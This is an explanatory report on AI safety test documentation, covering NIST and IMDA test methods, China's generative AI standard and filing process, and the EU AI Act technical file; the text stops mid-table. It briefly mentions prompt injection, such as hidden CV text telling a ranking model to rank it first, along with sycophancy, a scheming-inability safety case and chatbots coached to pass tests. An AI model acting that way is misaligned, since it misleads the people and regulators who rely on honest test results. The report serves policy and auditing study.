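# Pre-deployment safety test documentation for AI systems, and how regulators, buyers and auditors use it

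## Test results, test records and attestations

Pre-deployment safety test documentation records how an artificial intelligence (AI) system behaved in tests before its release or sale. The developer usually produces it. Regulators ask for it under AI and product laws, buyers ask for it in tenders and contracts, and auditors use it to check the developer's claims. It ranges from a spreadsheet of scores to a system card (or model card), which is a developer's published report on a model or system that includes its safety tests.

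Safety test files contain both test results and attestations. A test result reports what happened when someone tested a particular version. A test record documents the version, method, sample, tester and result of a single test. An attestation is a statement, based on a decision, that a product, process or organisation has been shown to meet stated requirements. A supplier may have test records without an attestation, or an attestation without any test records it can show a customer.

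### What testers look for, and how

The core list of risks is fairly stable. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) lists five for applications built on large language models, the networks that generate text in chatbots, in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). An application may get facts wrong or invent them, make decisions that treat some groups worse than others, produce hateful or illegal content, leak sensitive data, or give way to a hostile prompt that overrides its safeguards. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, add the risk of unauthorised action, such as a payment nobody approved. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testers, treats agent testing separately because the evaluator must also deal with the agent's reliability, the design of the surrounding software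 and the configuration of the sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent acts.

Most testing uses one of three methods. A benchmark has a fixed set of prompts, a scoring scale and a marker, which may be a simple rule, another language model or a person. Red teaming is a live search for weaknesses, often by people who attack the system. In a user trial, early customers or simulated users try the product under realistic conditions. IMDA considers benchmarks good at catching foreseeable failures but weak on rare failures and long conversations, so it recommends red teaming as well.

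The choice of method can change the verdict on the same product. In a pilot evaluation, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) published example scores for three applications under all three methods. Scores run up to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Trial with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
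| TV guide that must avoid spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The travel planner did worst in red teaming, the TV guide with ordinary users, and the meal planner on the fixed prompts. These figures illustrate the differences more than they measure them, because there were only three fixed prompts for the TV guide and eight for the meal planner. Still, a buyer who saw only the travel planner's fixed-prompt score would have thought the product nearly risk-free.

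The basic terms for AI testing are still unsettled. In August 2026 NIST was inviting comment on how to define "testing", "evaluation", "verification" and "validation" for AI, in its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

### The model and the system

A model is the trained network, and a system is the product around it, with its instructions, filters, data sources and tools. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction: a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, and a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface. Under a recital of the EU AI Act, a model likewise needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The European Commission concludes from that recital that an AI agent will typically count as a system.

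A company chatbot can have several components around the model. An input filter screens the user's message before the model receives it, and an output filter screens the reply. A system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, limits what the model should discuss. A retrieval component fetches documents from the company's files. Strong filters can make a product safe even when its model is weak, but a model that refused every dangerous request in the laboratory can still leak a customer's address once it has access to the customer database.

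*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much scaffolds, software that organises how a model works through a task, affect safety scores. The study ran the February 2026 versions of six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both without a scaffold and inside three kinds of scaffold, for 60,112 scored evaluations. Two of the scaffolds left the average safety score within two percentage points of the score without a scaffold. The third, which splits a question among several copies of the model and merges their replies, lowered the average by 7.3 points. Gringras links the drop to the splitting step, which removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing them on.

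Some individual results changed by more than the average. On a benchmark for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the splitting scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. One model's result in a given scaffold was therefore a poor guide to another model's result in the same scaffold. Opus 4.6 also built most of the test software, which is a good reason for another team to replicate the study, although the 7.3-point finding remained when Gringras excluded Opus. The benchmarks covered bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and excessive refusal, so the study did not directly measure how scaffolds affect more dangerous behaviour.

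*Safe for Whom?* (2025) reports that most safety evaluations examine isolated model replies, without the finished product's interface, users or setting. Companies that deploy applications seem to work differently. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) records that testers in a Singapore pilot covering 17 applications rarely used off-the-shelf model benchmarks, except to check content safety in public-facing applications.

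Specialists can also leave unclear which parts of a system their documents cover. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers could not tell whether the "AI model" in it meant the language model alone or also included the scaffold, memory, tools and guardrails.

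Sun and colleagues report that a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court faulted the system's developer, not the underlying model, because it found that the system's own components had elicited the behaviour. Test results showing no problems in the model alone would presumably have helped the defence little.

### "Refused 288 of 300" and "meets standard X"

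Suppose a supplier's file contains the sentences "this version refused 288 of 300 prohibited requests" and "this system meets standard X".

The tester who writes the refusal sentence is reporting a past event and is responsible for any error in the count, the version or the requests. The count works out to a refusal rate of 96 percent. If the 300 requests were a random sample of the prohibited requests that users will make, the true rate would probably be between about 93 and 98 percent, but test prompts are seldom a random sample. The sentence also leaves out how the chatbot handled permitted requests. A chatbot that refused everything would score 300 out of 300, which is one reason NIST counted it as a guardrail violation when an application withheld permitted information.

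The number of refusals counted depends on how a refusal is defined. Gringras used a language model as the judge, then checked how a simpler keyword classifier would have changed the results. The keyword classifier would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

The statement "this system meets standard X" is a judgement. The person or body making it has compared some evidence with a list of requirements, concluded that the evidence is enough, and is accountable for that conclusion. How much a reader learns from the statement depends on the standard, which may set a pass mark in advance that a test result must reach, or may only require the company to keep a written testing policy.

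Either sentence can be true while the other is false. If the count of 288 is accurate but the pass mark in standard X is 98 percent, or 294 refusals, the result is true and the attestation is false. The attestation could also be false because the system fails a requirement that the refusal test did not cover, such as protection against data leaks, or because the supplier weakened a filter after the test. If instead the tester miscounted, the system refused 270 requests, and the pass mark is 85 percent, or 255, then the result is false but the attestation is true, provided the system meets the other requirements. If standard X sets no refusal score, even a badly wrong count would not make the attestation false.

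### Who makes the statement

The established terms for test results, test records and attestations come from product regulation and are older than the current AI industry. They appear in *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), a vocabulary standard from the two main international standards bodies. Conformity assessment is the procedure for establishing whether a product, system or organisation meets specified requirements.

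In ISO/IEC's procedure, someone first determines the facts, for example by testing. Someone then reviews whether that work was suitable and sufficient, and someone decides whether it demonstrates that the object meets the requirements. Attestation, which follows the decision, is the issue of a statement that "fulfilment of specified requirements has been demonstrated". ISO/IEC's definition of testing allows a tester to add an opinion about the requirements to a test report, but an opinion without the review and the decision is not an attestation.

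An attestation has a scope, the range of objects or characteristics it covers, and a reader can rely on it only within that scope. ISO/IEC notes that the assurance does not in itself provide a contractual or other legal guarantee. Any legal force has to come from a statute or contract that refers to the attestation. The issuing body can later suspend or withdraw the attestation, for instance because the product no longer meets the requirements.

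What people call an attestation depends on who makes it.

| Party | Who that is | ISO/IEC's name for its attestation |
|---|---|---|
| First party | The maker or seller | Declaration |
| Second party | The buyer or user | No special name |
| Third party | Someone independent of both | Certification |

A self-declaration, such as the European declaration of conformity that a maker signs for a high-risk system, is a first-party attestation. An outside consultant who acts on the maker's behalf and under its control still does first-party work. Certification is attestation by an independent third party against a published standard. One standard that companies use is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management of AI within an organisation. ISO/IEC lists regulators that enforce consumer-protection law among its examples of second parties, because they represent the interests of users.

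"Audit" is the term most likely to mislead, because it doesn't specify who did the work. ISO/IEC defines an audit as gathering relevant information and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the object meets requirements set beforehand. A company can audit itself, a customer can audit a supplier, and an independent firm can audit either of them. The auditor is responsible for the findings, and a certification body issues a certificate only if it decides that the findings are sufficient. Some audits produce no certificate, only a report to the client, such as a SOC 2 report on a service company's controls.

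### Three readers and their decisions

A regulator has to decide whether the maker has complied with the law. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) points out that legal instruments like this set expectations without specifying how to carry out an audit. A regulator therefore cannot determine from a 96 percent refusal rate whether a system complies until a law, a standard or an official has defined the appropriate level.

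A buyer has to decide whether the system suits a particular use. IMDA rejects a universal pass mark because a medical diagnosis tool needs a different level of accuracy from a general enquiry service. Twelve failures in 300 might be tolerable in a legal department's drafting tool but unacceptable in a children's homework helper. NIST intends its draft guide to benchmark testing partly for procurement specialists, but it also cautions in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that such tests cannot meet every evaluation objective. Deployers in the Singapore pilot cared most about accuracy and robustness, the rules that applied to their own use case, and content safety, and a general refusal score addresses only part of this.

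To decide whether evidence supports a claim, an auditor needs the claim to be precise enough to check. Owotogbe and colleagues say that a robustness claim must identify the system or component, the acceptable behaviour with its pass criterion, and the conditions. Their example is an image classifier that must keep a minimum accuracy when the test images carry a stated level of noise. Good results on noisy images would not support a claim about robustness to fog.

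The auditor's access also limits what they can conclude. Some auditors can only send queries and observe the outputs. Others can inspect the model's internal values, or read the developer's code, documents and internal test results. An auditor with the full transcripts could confirm that this version refused 288 of 300 requests. The same auditor could still decline to confirm that the system "reliably refuses prohibited requests", because nobody had defined "reliably" or tested the system in the form customers would use.

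## China's national standard and its pass marks

China's national standard gives auditors figures for judging whether a generative AI service reliably refuses prohibited requests. The service should refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and at most 5 percent of a sample it ought to answer. A chatbot tested on 300 prohibited requests would need to refuse at least 285 to meet the first mark, so one that refused 288 would pass.

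The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is a national standard, numbered GB/T 45654-2025, that took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. Unlike the EU AI Act, which leaves the appropriate score open, it sets the size of the test, the sample an assessor draws and the passing score.

The letters GB/T mark the standard as recommended, so any legal force must come from other rules. Government rules issued in 2023 require providers of public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people to carry out a safety assessment and file with the internet regulator. The standard supports that filing. Its main text sets one pass mark for a service's answers, requiring 90 percent to be acceptable. The question banks, sample sizes and pass marks for refusals are in an appendix of reference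 methods, so in theory a provider could show compliance in another way.

An earlier version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually cited as TC260-003 after TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, already had question banks of the same size. It also required providers to pay attention to long-term risks, such as AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. The 2025 text drops that requirement, and those dangers do not appear by name in its list of risks.

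### The 31 risks

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the standard's 31 listed risks, which fall into five groups. The provider needs at least 50 test questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each risk in the others.

| Group | Risks | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values (8) | Inciting subversion of the state or the socialist system; endangering national security, interests or image; inciting separatism or undermining unity and stability; terrorism or extremism; ethnic hatred; violence, obscenity or pornography; false and harmful information; other illegal content | 400 |
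| Discrimination (9) | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health; other discrimination | 450 |
| Commercial violations (5) | Infringing intellectual property; breaching business ethics; disclosing trade secrets; monopolistic or unfair competition; other violations | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights (7) | Harm to physical or mental health; unauthorised use of a likeness; damage to reputation; damage to honour; breach of privacy; misuse of personal information; other violations | 140 |
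| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services, such as medical information (2) | Grossly inaccurate content; content that is not grossly wrong but does not help the user | 40 |

Many of these risks are political. A chatbot that gave an accurate but critical account of one-party rule could well lose marks under the first group. The minimums add to the political weighting by requiring at least 50 questions on harm to the national image but only 20 on harm to a user's physical or mental health. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, puts "correct" in quotation marks when describing the answers models must give.

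A chatbot cannot pass by refusing to discuss politics, because the questions it should answer include ones about China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs". Its answers must also be acceptable. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test in which three Chinese chatbots, questioned in simplified Chinese, all followed Beijing's official line on the political system, ideology and territorial claims. Foreign buyers should therefore be careful with a pass under the Chinese standard, because a high score may reflect political conformity as much as protection from harm.

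### Question banks, samples and judgements

The provider writes the test questions itself. The main question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, covering every language and type of content the service supports. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130, so the provider can choose which risks the other 870 questions cover, including risks where the service does well.

Two more banks, each with at least 500 questions, test refusals. One contains questions the service should refuse, with at least 20 on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. The other contains questions it should answer, with at least 20 on each of 13 subjects. The provider updates the banks at least once a month. It also keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering, which it updates weekly.

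Assessors then draw random samples. The sample sizes below are minimums.

| What the assessor checks | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
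| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items of each type | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, judged by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

Using both people and software to judge the answers is a sensible precaution, because Gringras's findings depended heavily on the choice of judge. A chatbot that refuses everything would also fail, because the standard sets one pass mark for refusing questions it should refuse and another for not refusing questions it should answer.

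Each item in the appendix sets out an evaluation method, the expected results and the judgement. For output safety, the assessor reads the provider's internal rules, runs the tests on answers and refusals, reviews the technical measures for accuracy and reliability, and checks the labels on generated images and videos. The expected results are that the rules and measures exist, the scores reach their pass marks and the labels meet national requirements. The judgement is "compliant" if all of these results are found and "non-compliant" if any is missing. A service with 97 percent acceptable answers would fail the item if it refused only 94 percent of prohibited questions.

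Some of the expected results depend only on documents. For accuracy, the assessor mostly checks that the provider has technical measures to improve it, and there is no separate score. Gross inaccuracy is one of the 31 risks, with a minimum of 20 questions, but it applies only to sensitive types of service.

The 90 percent mark applies to the model's output before any filtering, so it is a test of the model itself. Other requirements cover the system around the model, including screening of users' input, a complaints channel and enough monitoring staff for the size of the service.

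The provider must repeat its in-house safety assessment after an important update, and the assessor checks for a record of each repeat. The standard does not define "important". A monthly change to the question bank does not by itself trigger a new assessment, so a provider could be relying on a pass earned on questions it has since replaced.

### What the pass marks let through

A chatbot can give 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. Each bad answer counts the same, whether it promotes terrorism or gives useless financial information. The test questions are written to probe the listed risks, so the pass mark does not mean that one in ten everyday answers is bad.

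Chance also affects the result when a service is close to the pass mark. Suppose the questions are independent draws and the service's true rate of acceptable answers is 89 percent. In 1,000 answers, it would give 110 unacceptable ones on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11), or about 10. It needs 100 or fewer to pass, which is about one standard deviation below that average, so it would pass about one time in six.

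| True rate of acceptable answers | Chance of passing one check of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 88% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 91% | 88% |
| 92% | 99% |

The check distinguishes well between a system at 88 percent and one at 92 percent. Between 89 and 91 percent, a system may pass or fail by chance, so an auditor should ask for the actual count as well as the result.

The service has to pass twice, once with human judges and once with software. Both samples come from the same bank, and would share about half their questions if it held only 2,000, so the two checks are not fully independent. If they were, the 89 percent service would pass both about 3 percent of the time. The real chance is between 3 and 17 percent, assuming the human judges and the software apply the same standards.

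The refusal checks are looser because their samples are smaller. A service that truly refuses 94 percent of prohibited questions, one point below the pass mark, passes a 300-question check more than one time in four. The standard also does not limit how many samples a provider may draw in its own testing, or require it to report the failed ones. In four independent attempts at a single 1,000-question check, the 89 percent service has a slightly better than even chance of passing at least once.

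An average score can hide complete failure on one risk. The standard requires only 20 questions on breach of privacy. In a bank of 2,000 that is 1 percent, so a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten. A service that fails all ten loses one percentage point. If it would otherwise score 95 percent, it scores 94 and still passes easily, even though it disclosed personal information every time it was asked.

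Some models score much lower in one category than they do overall. *CHiSafetyBench* (2024) is a Chinese benchmark with five areas and 31 categories taken from the standard's earlier version. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) used multiple-choice questions across the 31 categories and found that DeepSeek-V3 got 84.17 percent right overall but only 66.96 percent on discrimination. DeepSeek-R1 got 71.14 percent overall and 50.22 percent on discrimination. These scores do not show how either model would do on the official checks, because multiple-choice questions test whether a model recognises risky content, not whether it avoids it in free text.

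Suppose, for example, that a service gives acceptable answers to 67 percent of the discrimination questions, close to V3's score. With the minimum of 50 questions on each of the nine kinds of discrimination, about 225 of the 1,000 sampled questions would be about discrimination, and the service would give unacceptable answers to about 74 of them. It could still pass if it gave no more than 26 unacceptable answers to the other 775 questions, or acceptable answers to about 97 percent of them.

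A separate pass mark for each risk would expose such failures, but the standard doesn't set any. Separate marks would require larger samples, because ten good answers out of ten are weak evidence that the next hundred will be good. In the meantime, a provider could publish its score for each risk alongside the average.

### How officials use the file

A provider files through the regulator's office in its province. According to the Guangzhou municipal government's undated guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the file includes a safety assessment report, the service agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for labelling training data, the blocked keywords and the test questions. The provider also supplies test accounts with and without its additional moderation layer, so officials can compare the model's own answers with what a customer would see.

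Under the Guangzhou guide, provincial officials review the documents and run technical tests. If the service passes, they send the file to the national regulator, which reviews it again and issues a filing number. If the service fails at the provincial stage, the provider revises its documents or adjusts the model in response to the officials' comments, then resubmits. If it fails at the national stage, the provider has to start a new filing.

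Officials also put their own questions to the models. NBC Chicago's *Socialist AI*, relaying a Financial Times report, describes local officials testing models with questions, many of them about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping. No official account describes what these tests contain. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, draws on interviews held between April and June 2024 with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through filing. The lawyers described repeated rounds of fine-tuning until officials were satisfied, and some believed that the regulator had outsourced the testing to other agencies. They disagreed about whether provincial offices tested models or only forwarded the paperwork, and practice may have varied by province.

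Officials have reportedly asked for far more test questions than the written minimum. A July 2024 Wall Street Journal article, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, put the number at 20,000 to 70,000, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model should decline. About half of the questions to be declined concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A larger question bank makes the test harder to memorise, but it can also mean that a random sample contains even fewer questions on a neglected risk. If a provider with 20,000 questions included only the minimum of 20 on privacy, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one.

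The register grew from 748 completed filings to 1,245 in the ten months to 31 October 2026. The earlier total comes from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the later one from the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice for September and October, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The notice records 133 new filings in those two months and only one change to an existing filing. Companies update their models often, so they have presumably kept most repeat assessments in their own records.

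Another 955 applications had completed registration, a lighter procedure for applications that call a model someone else has already filed. That was up from 435 at the end of 2025. The Guangzhou guide exempts these applications from submitting a safety assessment report, so a company can add its own instructions, data sources and tools to a filed model without giving the regulator a full report on the resulting system.

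Failures do not appear in the register. One of the lawyers told Bit Wise that a company cannot really "fail", because it adjusts the model and tries again, although some companies may keep doing this for a long time. Scholars have disagreed over whether the process is registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many firms now merely register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought regulators had made the process more like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Sheehan's description fits the evidence better for public chatbots, since officials can test a service before release and keep it offline.

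An application already online must display the name of its model and the filing or registration number. A filing number gives a buyer evidence that officials accepted the service at some point. The regulator's notices contain no scores, so the buyer cannot tell a service that got 90 percent from one that got 99, or see which risks a service handled badly.

### Doubts about enforcement, and the case for fixed marks

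In a note to its translation of the State Administration for Market Regulation standard, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given fierce competition and rapid turnover of models. Its examples of the added detail concern personal information and copyrighted works in training data. Rules on training data are harder to enforce than rules on chatbot answers, because an official with a test account cannot see what went into training.

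The answers have a different weakness, which is that the provider writes the questions and may also mark them. A provider could reach 90 percent with a worse model than a competitor's by choosing easier questions. Some companies also pay for coaching. TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies…* summarises a Wall Street Journal report on agencies that work like test-prep services, training chatbots to meet the censorship requirements. Coaching may improve a chatbot's behaviour generally, or only on questions like those in the test. Officials' own unpublished questions are the best protection against that narrower kind of improvement.

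The tests also consist largely of fixed questions. The method for output safety includes no red teaming or long conversations. To assess how a system handles hostile inputs, the assessor looks for monitoring systems and logs. *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025) reports findings that fit this pattern. Researchers outside China found Chinese chatbots safer by some measures, with less violence and pornography and less risk of steering people towards self-harm. But Sheehan told Woo that in recent tests Chinese chatbots were easier than American ones to trick in English into giving dangerous information.

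American researchers who ran Chinese models on their own computers also found that much of the censorship vanished, according to Woo. This raises doubts about whether the models would pass the standard, whose main pass mark applies to raw output, but it does not prove they would fail. The researchers did not use the official questions, and the downloaded version may have differed from the filed one. A company that downloads a Chinese model should still test that copy itself, whatever number the hosted service displays.

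Fixed marks still have practical advantages. A provider knows what score it needs before it applies, and an official who rejects a service at 86 percent does not have to argue about what "appropriate" means. Fixed marks also provide the pass criterion that Owotogbe and colleagues say an auditor needs before checking a claim.

Sheehan also credits the Chinese approach with making enforcement more streamlined and reasonable, because regulators who had only a crude understanding of algorithms in 2022 spent years designing tests with companies and reviewing the results. Companies, researchers and officials worked out the details together in technical standards. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 text. Their involvement probably made the tests workable, but it also meant that companies helped set the pass marks they had to meet.

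Sheehan reports that early on, some companies waited several months for approval and others moved from generative AI to industrial applications. Chinese developers still largely caught up with their American competitors, which he attributes mainly to talent, capital and computing power. Their progress is good evidence that a country can impose demanding tests without stopping its AI industry, but weaker evidence that the tests made the products safer, because the regulator publishes neither the scores nor the failures.

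IMDA's objection to a universal pass mark also applies to the Chinese standard, which sets the same 90 percent mark for a service that suggests recipes and one that answers medical questions. For medical information, psychological counselling, financial information and other sensitive uses, the standard also requires protective measures appropriate to the level of risk, but it sets no numerical threshold for those measures.

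## The European technical file for high-risk systems

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system is the company that puts it on the market under its own name. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before release against metrics and thresholds that the provider itself has chosen in advance to suit the system's purpose. The provider then gathers its test records in a technical file and, for most high-risk uses, decides for itself whether the file shows compliance.

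Software that ranks job applicants goes through the whole procedure. Annex III of the Act lists recruitment among the high-risk uses, and *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, gives hiring as a key example. Article 6 exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, and scoring applicants on their CVs is profiling. The Commission issued draft guidelines on borderline products. According to *EU AI Act* (2026), a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, they cover the classification thresholds, the role of human oversight and interconnected systems.

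Providers of such software do not have to comply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the law to postpone the high-risk rules and has been in force since 27 July 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems, including hiring software. The date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively.

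A system that is already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. In 2028, an employer could therefore be using a ranking tool that has never needed a European technical file.

### The test records in the file

Under Article 11 the provider must draw up the file before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. Annex IV sets the minimum contents. The right-hand column below gives hypothetical examples of what the provider of a ranking tool might file.

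| Annex IV requires | The ranking tool's file might contain |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose, version and relation to earlier versions | Ranks applicants for office jobs; version 3.2, retrained since 3.1 |
| Validation and testing procedures, and the main characteristics of the data | How testers ran 2,000 past applications through the tool, and which employers, countries and years they came from |
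| Metrics for accuracy, robustness, the Act's other requirements and potentially discriminatory impacts | Agreement with experienced recruiters; changes in rank when only a CV's layout changes; shortlisting rates for women and men |
| Test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed | The tool's output for each application, and a report signed by the head of testing |
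| Expected accuracy overall and for the groups the system will be used on | Agreement rates by sex, age band and language |
| Reasons why the performance metrics are appropriate | Why agreement with recruiters is a fair measure of a good ranking |
| Cybersecurity measures | Protection against hidden text in a CV that tells the model to rank it first |
| Harmonised standards applied, or the solutions used instead | The provider's own method for measuring bias |

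The file must also cover the system's design, its training data, human oversight, risk management and the plan for monitoring the system after sale. The annex requires "all test reports", so a provider that ran five tests and filed only the best report would break the rule. China's national standard does not require providers to report failed attempts.

The signature identifies who is responsible for the report, but that person can be the provider's own employee. Annex IV also doesn't require a minimum sample size, particular tests or a particular score.

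Suppose the provider sets a pass mark of 85 percent agreement with experienced recruiters, then tests version 3.2 of its tool on applications from 1,000 women and 1,000 men. The tool agrees with the recruiters on 88 percent of applications in each group, so it passes. It also shortlists 30 percent of the men and 24 percent of the women. If the applications are a random sample, the true gap is probably between about 2 and 10 percentage points.

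Annex IV requires the provider to report a metric for discriminatory effects but does not determine whether a six-point gap is acceptable. The equal agreement rates do not determine this either, because if the recruiters favoured men, a tool that copied them well would score high on accuracy and still discriminate. An auditor should therefore read the provider's reasons for choosing a metric before reading the score.

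Differences are also harder to detect in small groups. If the sample included only 50 applicants with a disability and the tool shortlisted 24 percent of them, the margin of error would be about 12 points either way. The provider could report no significant difference simply because it tested too few people to find one.

Comparing results by ethnic origin or disability requires personal data that EU privacy law specially protects. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets conditions for using such data in a new Article 4a. A provider may use it to detect and correct bias only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The article also lets deployers, here the employers who use the tool, process such data to check for bias themselves. Their test could be better than the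 provider's because it would use data from their own applicants.

The provider must delete the protected data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, but it must keep the technical file for ten years. An auditor who wants to repeat the bias test in the fifth year may therefore have the signed report but not the data. Providers should at least keep the counts for each group, a description of the sample and the code that produced the results.

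### A shorter form for smaller firms

Smaller providers can give the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up. The original Act offered this to small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets. The amendment extends it to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 staff and higher financial limits. The Act already required every provider's quality management system to be proportionate to the organisation's size, and the amendment adds only that this applies in particular to these two groups.

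Notified bodies, the independent assessors that member states designate under the Act, must accept the form but may still find the evidence in it inadequate. The amended Article 11 still requires documentation that demonstrates compliance. The amended Article 17 keeps the same "degree of rigour" for providers of every size, so a ten-person company may describe its bias test more briefly but must still run the test.

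### From the file to the CE mark

Once the ranking tool's file is complete, its provider follows the internal control procedure in Annex VI, which does not require an outsider to read the file before the tool is sold. The provider checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, which includes having written procedures for testing before, during and after development. It then examines the file to decide whether the tool meets the Act's requirements, and checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the file.

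The provider then signs the EU declaration of conformity under Article 47, a first-party attestation based on the test records. The declaration identifies the system, gives the signatory's name and function, and lists any harmonised standards the provider relied on. It also states that the provider issues it under its sole responsibility, but it does not include test scores.

The provider then adds the CE mark, which a purely digital product can display in its interface or through a machine-readable code. The mark adds no evidence. On a ranking tool, it means only that the provider has declared the tool compliant. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number appears beside the mark, so a buyer can tell whether anyone outside the company assessed the product.

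Before the sale, the provider also registers the tool in an EU database. The entry includes the intended purpose, a short description of the inputs and operating logic, a copy of the declaration and the instructions for use. Article 13 requires those instructions to state the accuracy found in testing and, when appropriate, performance for specific groups. A buyer should learn more from the European entry than from a Chinese filing number, which comes with no scores. The test logs and full reports stay with the provider, and a buyer who wants them has to negotiate access, for instance through the EU's model purchasing clauses.

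A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Replacing the language model inside the ranking tool would probably count. If a system keeps learning after sale, the provider can avoid repeated assessments by including the expected changes, and tests of them, in the original file.

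### Which systems need an outside assessor

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration, courts and the other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The provider, under Annex VI |
| Biometric systems, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
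| Biometric systems, where it has not, or where none exist | A notified body, under Annex VII |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |

If the same company sold facial recognition without applying such standards, a notified body would examine both its quality management system and its technical file. Under Annex VII, the body can access the training and test data where necessary. It can also ask for more evidence or further tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. As a last resort, it can access the trained model, including its parameters. For a biometric system, the certificate lasts up to four years, and any change that could affect compliance needs the notified body's approval.

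The regulation of July 2026 also changed the procedure for products. A medical device's normal assessment already covered the AI requirements. The new Article 43(3) adds an assessment of the provider's quality management system under the AI Act, with the follow-up audits in Annex VII. But the Commission must also specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act requirements it will limit because a product's own law protects people at least as well. A device maker preparing a file now therefore cannot be sure which parts it will need.

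### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act sets no scores, so technical standards will have to supply most of the detail. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* traces this arrangement to European product safety law and contrasts it with the EU's approach to data protection and online platforms. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes harmonised standards as translating legal requirements into technical specifications. The Commission requests these standards, and JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes the ones for AI.

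A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Under Article 40, as quoted in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the presumption applies only if the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal, and only as far as the standard covers the requirement, so a provider whose tool ranks women unfairly could not rely on a standard on logging.

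By late 2026, only one of these standards, EN 18286 on quality management systems, had reached that stage. Its draft circulated as prEN 18286. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published a decision on it in the Official Journal. Before then, a company could use the standard as guidance, but following it did not yet give a presumption of conformity.

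The table combines a list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, with European Parliament Research's report that every other requested standard was still in development in October 2026.

| Subject | Standard | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
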